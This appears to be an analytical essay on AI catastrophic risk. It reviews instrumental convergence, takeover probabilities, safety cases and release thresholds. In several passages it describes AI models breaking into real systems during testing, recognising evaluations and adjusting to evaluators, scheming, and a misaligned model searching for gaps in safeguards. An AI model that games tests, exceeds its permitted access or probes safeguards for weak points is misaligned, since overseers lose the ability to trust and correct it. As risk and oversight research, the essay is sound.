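A misaligned AI would not necessarily turn against people. Those who expect it to usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the longer argument that AI systems might seek power, obtain it and cause a catastrophe as a result.

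Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. People often confuse the two, but the second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* gives the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that he would always be better off with more.

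A simple model shows the gap. Suppose an AI system achieves its main goal with probability *p*₀ if it leaves people in charge and *p*₁ if it tries to take over. Let *V* be the value it places on the goal, and *C* the value it places on whatever a takeover would damage, such as people's lives and wishes. It prefers to take over only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*

Instrumental convergence is a reason to think *p*₁ is often higher than *p*₀. But if the system already succeeds 90% of the time and a takeover would raise its success rate to 99%, it gains only 0.09*V*, so a *C* of 0.1*V* is enough to deter it. To predict a takeover, we also need to assume that *C* is very small or the gain is very large.

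In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. The idea is more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and *p*₁ − *p*₀ is also likely to be largest for such an agent. J. Dmitri Gallow finds that some of the traditional arguments may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about the AI's goals.

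Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024) challenges those attempts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A researcher who proved some of the theorems concedes in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one result was "a bit tautological", though he still thought there was a good chance that a general theorem exists.

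The incidents of summer 2026 are relevant to *C* because they support one part of the argument for danger and weaken another. The models gave too little weight to the harm they did to outsiders, but Anthropic found no sign that they wanted power for themselves.

### A shared picture of goals

All three arguments are strongest if future AI systems have stable, long-term goals and plan how to achieve them. A schemer needs such a goal to have a reason to wait, and Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares put too much emphasis on such goals. He also acknowledges in *Scheming AIs* that some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming he knows of. Several arguments for danger could therefore fail together, just as several safety arguments could, and warnings from two people who rely on them are not fully independent.

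Belrose and Pope reject this account. They think models learn a collection of context-dependent habits, which people later describe as a goal. Anthropic's finding that its models had no goal beyond the assigned task fits their view. But the same models broke into real systems, so some risk would remain even if every argument about long-term goals failed.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to estimate the risk without describing how a catastrophe would happen. They list four ways for humanity to survive:

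- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the necessary research.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances that each route works, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

*P*(humanity is destroyed) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

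If each route has a 50% chance of working, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. "Destroyed" includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% unreasonable because each route faces serious obstacles. For example, countries and companies that are racing each other will struggle to agree on a ban, and detection would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%.

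The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. For example, humanity might survive because many powerful AI systems keep each other in check, even if people cannot control any of them. Adding a fifth entry for "any other way of surviving" does not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Lists of ways for AI to destroy us can also leave some out, which makes the risk look too low, so he suggests using them for a lower bound.

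In a reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to include Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but that would be unusual.

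The comparison is weak because everyone knows a lot about parties, while nobody has seen a society live alongside superintelligent AI. Arithmetic supports their reply better than the comparison does. A missing route with probability *s* of working multiplies the risk by 1 − *s*. If the risk is 6.25% with the listed routes, a missing one with a 50% chance of working reduces it to about 3%. To reduce the risk to 0.1%, the missing route would need a more than 98% chance of working.

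The true risk could also be higher than this result. Just as people may have missed whole routes, they may have missed ways for the listed ones to fail. If an unnoticed problem lowers alignment's chance of working from 50% to 30%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone who has no idea how likely each route is should also raise their estimate of the risk because of how the routes depend on each other.

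### Is a smarter system unpredictable in principle?

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more basic doubt in an essay for a contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. They argue that to know a system is aligned, we have to predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They call this the prediction problem, and criticise AI safety researchers for a paradigm that assumes somebody will eventually find a technical solution to alignment.

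One argument concludes that no fairly simple procedure can predict for certain that a highly intelligent system will act safely. Its first premise is that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. Its second is that if such a procedure existed, the system could run it on itself. The system could then predict its own decisions, which contradicts the first premise.

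At most, this rules out certainty, and no one making a safety case claims to be certain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that people can often predict their own choices with high probability, such as whether they will have ice cream for dinner. But they argue that probable safety is not enough when human survival is at stake, unless we can prove how large the error might be. They also appeal to a theorem from control theory that anything controlling a system must have a structure matching that system's. A program able to control a superintelligence might then be as hard to predict as the superintelligence itself.

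They decline to give a probability of catastrophe because the behaviour of smarter systems lies behind an "epistemic event horizon", but they also say their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely. These positions are compatible, because someone can think alignment research lowers the risk less than people hope without knowing how large the risk was originally. But unpredictable behaviour is not necessarily harmful, so they need another reason to expect harm.

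### Which prior should we return to?

Someone who doubts the arguments for both safety and danger still has to decide what to believe without them. One view is that the doubts largely cancel out and leave a modest prior probability of disaster. On this view, advanced AI is like earlier new technologies, none of which ended humanity, though many frightened people. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a technology had ended humanity, no one would be alive to observe it.

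On another view, ignorance is itself a reason for caution, because advanced AI is like other complicated projects that have to work the first time, and many things must go right for it to be safe. Suppose we express our ignorance by giving each step a 50% chance. The risk is then 6.25% if destruction requires four separate failures, but 93.75% if survival requires four separate successes. Vredenburgh notes that Cappelen and colleagues likewise reverse the usual starting point by assuming destruction and looking for ways to escape it.

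A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defended the cautious view by saying that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. Outcomes that make up a tiny share of the possibilities can still be likely if the process favours them, and nobody knows how strongly AI training favours friendliness.

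Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold a third view, on which no past case resembles a system smarter than us closely enough to supply a number. Under the correction for flawed arguments, these three views amount to different fallback probabilities, the risk one should assume if an argument fails. Suppose an argument for danger implies a 90% risk if it is sound:

| Chance the argument is sound | Modest prior (fallback 1%) | Ignorance supports caution (fallback 50%) | No usable prior (fallback unknown) |
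|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 50% | 0.9–99.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 54% | 9–99% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 70% | 45–95% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that people can agree about how good an argument is and still disagree enormously about the risk. They also show why equal doubts about the arguments for danger and for safety do not cancel out. An argument for danger with only a 10% chance of being sound still contributes nine percentage points of risk, whereas an argument for safety has to be very reliable to justify a very low figure. But a critic has to justify the 10%, and the argument has to imply a high risk if it is sound. The weak form of instrumental convergence, in which power is useful for many goals, does not imply a high risk.

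Christiano's forecast shows how such judgements combine. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. If a takeover requires such a system, and his 10% chance of takeover in the same year also assumes no slowdown, his figures imply that the system would have about a 30% chance of taking over. He gives each current approach at most an even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

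He also argues that the good record of earlier models is unreliable evidence, because AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Someone who trusts that record more could accept his forecast of how fast AI will advance and still put the risk of a takeover far below 10%. People will probably know by November 2027 whether a system that powerful exists. If it doesn't, they will have learned little about whether his 30% was right.

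## How much confidence is enough to train or deploy a model?

Two people can agree on how risky a model is and still disagree about whether to release it. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner thought the threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

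Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) illustrates it with studies of the chemical dioxin. Toxicologists who demand very strong evidence before concluding that dioxin causes cancer in animals will raise few false alarms, but they will miss some real effects. False alarms cost industry money, and missed effects harm public health. Douglas argues that scientists also face this trade-off earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. AI testers face it whenever they classify an ambiguous transcript. A company that counts only blatant misbehaviour will report a lower rate than one that also counts doubtful cases, even if their models behave identically.

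Critics reply that scientists can keep such values out of their work. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) reviews several versions of this reply. Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should only assign probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Isaac Levi distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç warn that letting social values set the standard of evidence encourages wishful thinking.

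Releasing a model is an action, so even someone who agrees with Levi can accept that the stakes matter to the decision. The warning about wishful thinking applies to the risk estimate. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to classify doubtful transcripts as harmless, so it should publish those judgements and let someone else decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A worked threshold

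Suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit *B*, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much. Release is worthwhile on average only if

*P*(*X*) × 1,000*B* < *B*

so the probability of catastrophe, *P*(*X*), has to be below 1 in 1,000. The developer's argument puts it at 1 in 10,000, which looks comfortable. But if the argument has a probability *f* of being flawed, and the fallback probability is 1 in 100, the correction for flawed arguments requires

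0.0001 × (1 − *f*) + 0.01 × *f* < 0.001

which means that *f* must be below 0.0009 ÷ 0.0099, or about 9%. A developer whose argument has a 10% chance of being flawed should therefore hold the model back, although the argument's own figure is ten times better than the limit.

| Cost of catastrophe ÷ benefit | Fallback probability | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 49% |
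| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |

If people had good independent reasons to put the fallback probability below 1 in 1,000, they could release the model without relying on the argument.

The ratio of 1,000 is only an example, and a limit on the risk from each model doesn't by itself limit the total risk from a series of them. Twenty models that each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 have a combined risk of about 2%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a limit of about 0.25% on the existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something as bad) that a company causes over its lifetime, though he is sympathetic to a figure as high as 1%. Dividing 0.25% equally among 20 models would allow each a risk of about 1 in 8,000.

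Developers can also delay a model's release. Suppose a month's delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The delay is then worthwhile if the extra month of checking lowers the risk by more than 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. For a model with a corrected risk of about 1 in 900, that is a reduction of less than a tenth. A delay can therefore be a good idea even when the model already meets the threshold.

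### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places the burden differently for AI development as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under that rule, development continues when the evidence on whether safe AI is possible is inconclusive. Amodei does want the law to require risk assessments for individual models.

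The developer is also a poor judge of its own case because it receives much of the benefit and bears little of the harm. If a catastrophe would cost the company only 50 times what it gains from a release, it has a financial reason to accept a risk of up to 1 in 50, which is 20 times the limit in the example. Dave Karpf raises this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asks whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

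David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said that the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### How competition changes the comparison

A developer may argue that if it withholds its model, people will use a more dangerous one from a rival. Suppose the developer's model has a risk of 1 in 900 and the rival's has a risk of 1 in 300. If releasing the developer's model would draw away enough users to halve the rival's risk, the release removes a risk of 1 in 600 and adds one of 1 in 900. This makes the world slightly safer, even though the developer's model fails the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

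Greenblatt accepts this kind of reasoning for a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals, but he expects the leaders of less responsible companies to tell themselves the same thing. The argument also holds only if the release displaces the rival's model. If both models end up in wide use, the release only adds to the risk, and it may push the rival to move faster. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field, but believes Anthropic can make up for this by getting others to copy its safety practices.

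Shared assumptions weaken the argument further. The developer thinks its model is three times safer because it has tested the model more thoroughly, but if both companies' tests miss the same unknown danger, the difference may be much smaller. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, writing for MIRI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, complain that Anthropic has never published a numerical estimate of the risk it causes that could be compared with the risk it prevents.

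Companies do sometimes stop training for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But that pause followed a known incident, and was much easier to justify than waiting years for a convincing safety case while rivals continue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the company should hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that formal safety standards need outside enforcement, according to thezvi's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026). A rule that binds every developer would mostly remove a company's excuse that a worse developer will go first if it waits.

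### What to do with an argument that falls short

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who do not speak for all of MIRI, reviewed five company frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A good framework should help people avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones they still can't detect. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first, some touched on the second, and hardly any dealt with the third.

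Collman and colleagues mainly object that the frameworks list risks without estimating the total. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the threats it left out carried substantial risk. But the policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that "we don't understand this" is a very different claim from "the risk from this is below *x*%". They want developers to publish numerical estimates of the risk from every source, including unknown ones, and the total risk they would accept.

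Anthropic's 2026 reports now include a term for risk through unlisted routes, but they rate the risk in words, so a reader still cannot compare the total with a threshold. A number would allow the comparison, but it could also give false comfort, as the NASA managers' figure for the shuttle did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes an easier change, asking Anthropic to add a section called "Risks Not Considered" and explain each omission. This would cover persuasive AI, but not dangers nobody has thought of.

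Greenblatt estimated that if companies built AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, they would have less than a 20% chance of succeeding in making high-assurance safety cases. The obstacles include protecting the model from theft by the most capable governments and ruling out scheming. Even if all the evidence turned out favourable, which he thought unlikely, he could imagine the probability of scheming falling only to about 3%. To reach 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk another twelvefold. He also points out that a model may well be safe even if nobody can show it.

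He therefore wants developers to publish risk reports, which compile the evidence about catastrophic risk at a company and discuss the biggest problems with its precautions. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He still wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

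Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising a poor imitation of the method. They are right about the method as engineers intend it, but the choice between a safety case and a risk report still matters when the evidence is bad. If a regulator requires a safety case, a developer that cannot make one has to stop, whereas a developer can publish an alarming risk report and release the model anyway. Greenblatt's approach makes sense if nobody would enforce the requirement to stop, but it gives up too much if a regulator would.

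OpenAI takes a middle position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Applying the requirement to training is an important change because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, before any decision about public release.

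In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes some strong internal checks in the guidelines. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. These checks should make it harder for a deadline to override a known objection. They are less effective against assumptions that everyone at OpenAI shares, because the dissenter and the leaders all work there.

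Defenders of safety cases think even a weak one is useful because writing it exposes its assumptions. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from helping researchers think more clearly. He says that working on such cases made him take seriously misbehaviour that is too rare for tests to catch. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case supports this view. The reviewers could challenge the premise about exceptional stealth only because DeepMind had written down so much of its reasoning. But the Nimrod's safety case was weak too, and it reassured people who should have kept looking for hazards. A developer can get the benefit and avoid some of this danger by publishing a weak case as a list of open problems and not treating it as permission to proceed.

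### Precautions against failures nobody has thought of

Some precautions limit the harm if an argument turns out to be wrong, which lowers the fallback probability. In the worked example, halving that probability to 1 in 200 would let the developer accept an 18% chance that the argument was flawed, instead of 9%. Other precautions help people discover the flaw sooner.

A safety margin is a precaution of the first kind. Engineers design a bridge to carry much more than the heaviest load they expect, and the extra strength helps whatever causes an unexpected load. AI developers do something similar when they tighten security at an early sign of a dangerous ability, well before the ability appears. This protects them if their tests have understated what the model can do. It does not help with a danger that depends on some other ability, just as Boeing's allowance for a 40-inch crack did not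 save the Aloha aircraft from a row of many tiny cracks. According to Collman and colleagues, nuclear plants have so many overlapping safeguards that they can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once. To copy this, an AI developer needs safeguards that do not all depend on the same assumption.

Increasing capability in small steps gives unknown problems a chance to appear in a mild form first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's November essay, as quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), proposes waiting at least 60 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones, and commits Anthropic to 14 days. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

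The length of the wait matters. If people take 60 days on average to notice a new kind of problem, and are equally likely to notice it on any day until they do, they have a 63% chance of noticing it within 60 days but only a 21% chance within 14. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in, so neither wait would have been long enough. Small steps also fail if a danger first appears in a form that nobody can survive, which is Yudkowsky's main worry.

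A deployment is reversible if the developer can withdraw the model after releasing it. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company also describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, so a problem that appears at one stage need not reach the next. Stopping a model works against unknown failures because the operator doesn't need to know the cause. However, the operator does need to notice that something is wrong, and AISI took three days to notice its incident. Stopping a model also cannot undo what it has already done, such as sabotaging research, and a developer cannot withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

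Incident reporting lets all developers learn about a failure that none of them had thought of. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry investigates near misses partly for this purpose. If five developers share an unknown flaw that would cause each of them one noticeable incident every five years, a developer working alone would wait five years on average for the first warning, but five who report to each other would wait one. This kind of sharing has already helped in AI, where Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI disclosed its incident. OpenAI's guidelines call for publishing the findings of serious investigations, and the United States and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline. But incidents can be reported only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed.

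Conditions that void a safety argument guard best against unknown failures when they describe a result instead of a cause. If a developer promises to reconsider its argument when a model breaks into a system it was told to leave alone, the promise applies whatever caused the behaviour. Anthropic's load-bearing claims come with some conditions of this kind, but an event that casts doubt on a claim doesn't oblige the company to stop anything. OpenAI's guidelines go further by calling for a plan to pause all affected training runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate the safety case. Someone still has to decide whether the problem is serious enough, and outsiders would trust that decision more if the developer had agreed the conditions with them in advance.

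Developers have made the least use of threat scenarios kept secret from the people who design the safeguards. OpenAI's dissenting report comes closest, but its author responds to a finished argument and does not have to keep any tests secret. An outside group could write 40 ways for a model to cause serious harm and reveal them only after the safeguards were complete. If the safeguards stopped all 40 in simulations, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the safeguards would fail against fewer than about 7% of scenarios of the same kind.

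The test works only once, because once the designers have seen the 40 scenarios, they can build defences against them. It also can't reveal threats that the outside group wouldn't think of, so the group should include people with backgrounds unlike the designers'. A misaligned model might also search for the gaps. If safeguards cover 93% of the possible routes, an accident that follows a route at random has a 7% chance of getting through, but a model that can look for a weak point without getting caught may succeed nearly every time.
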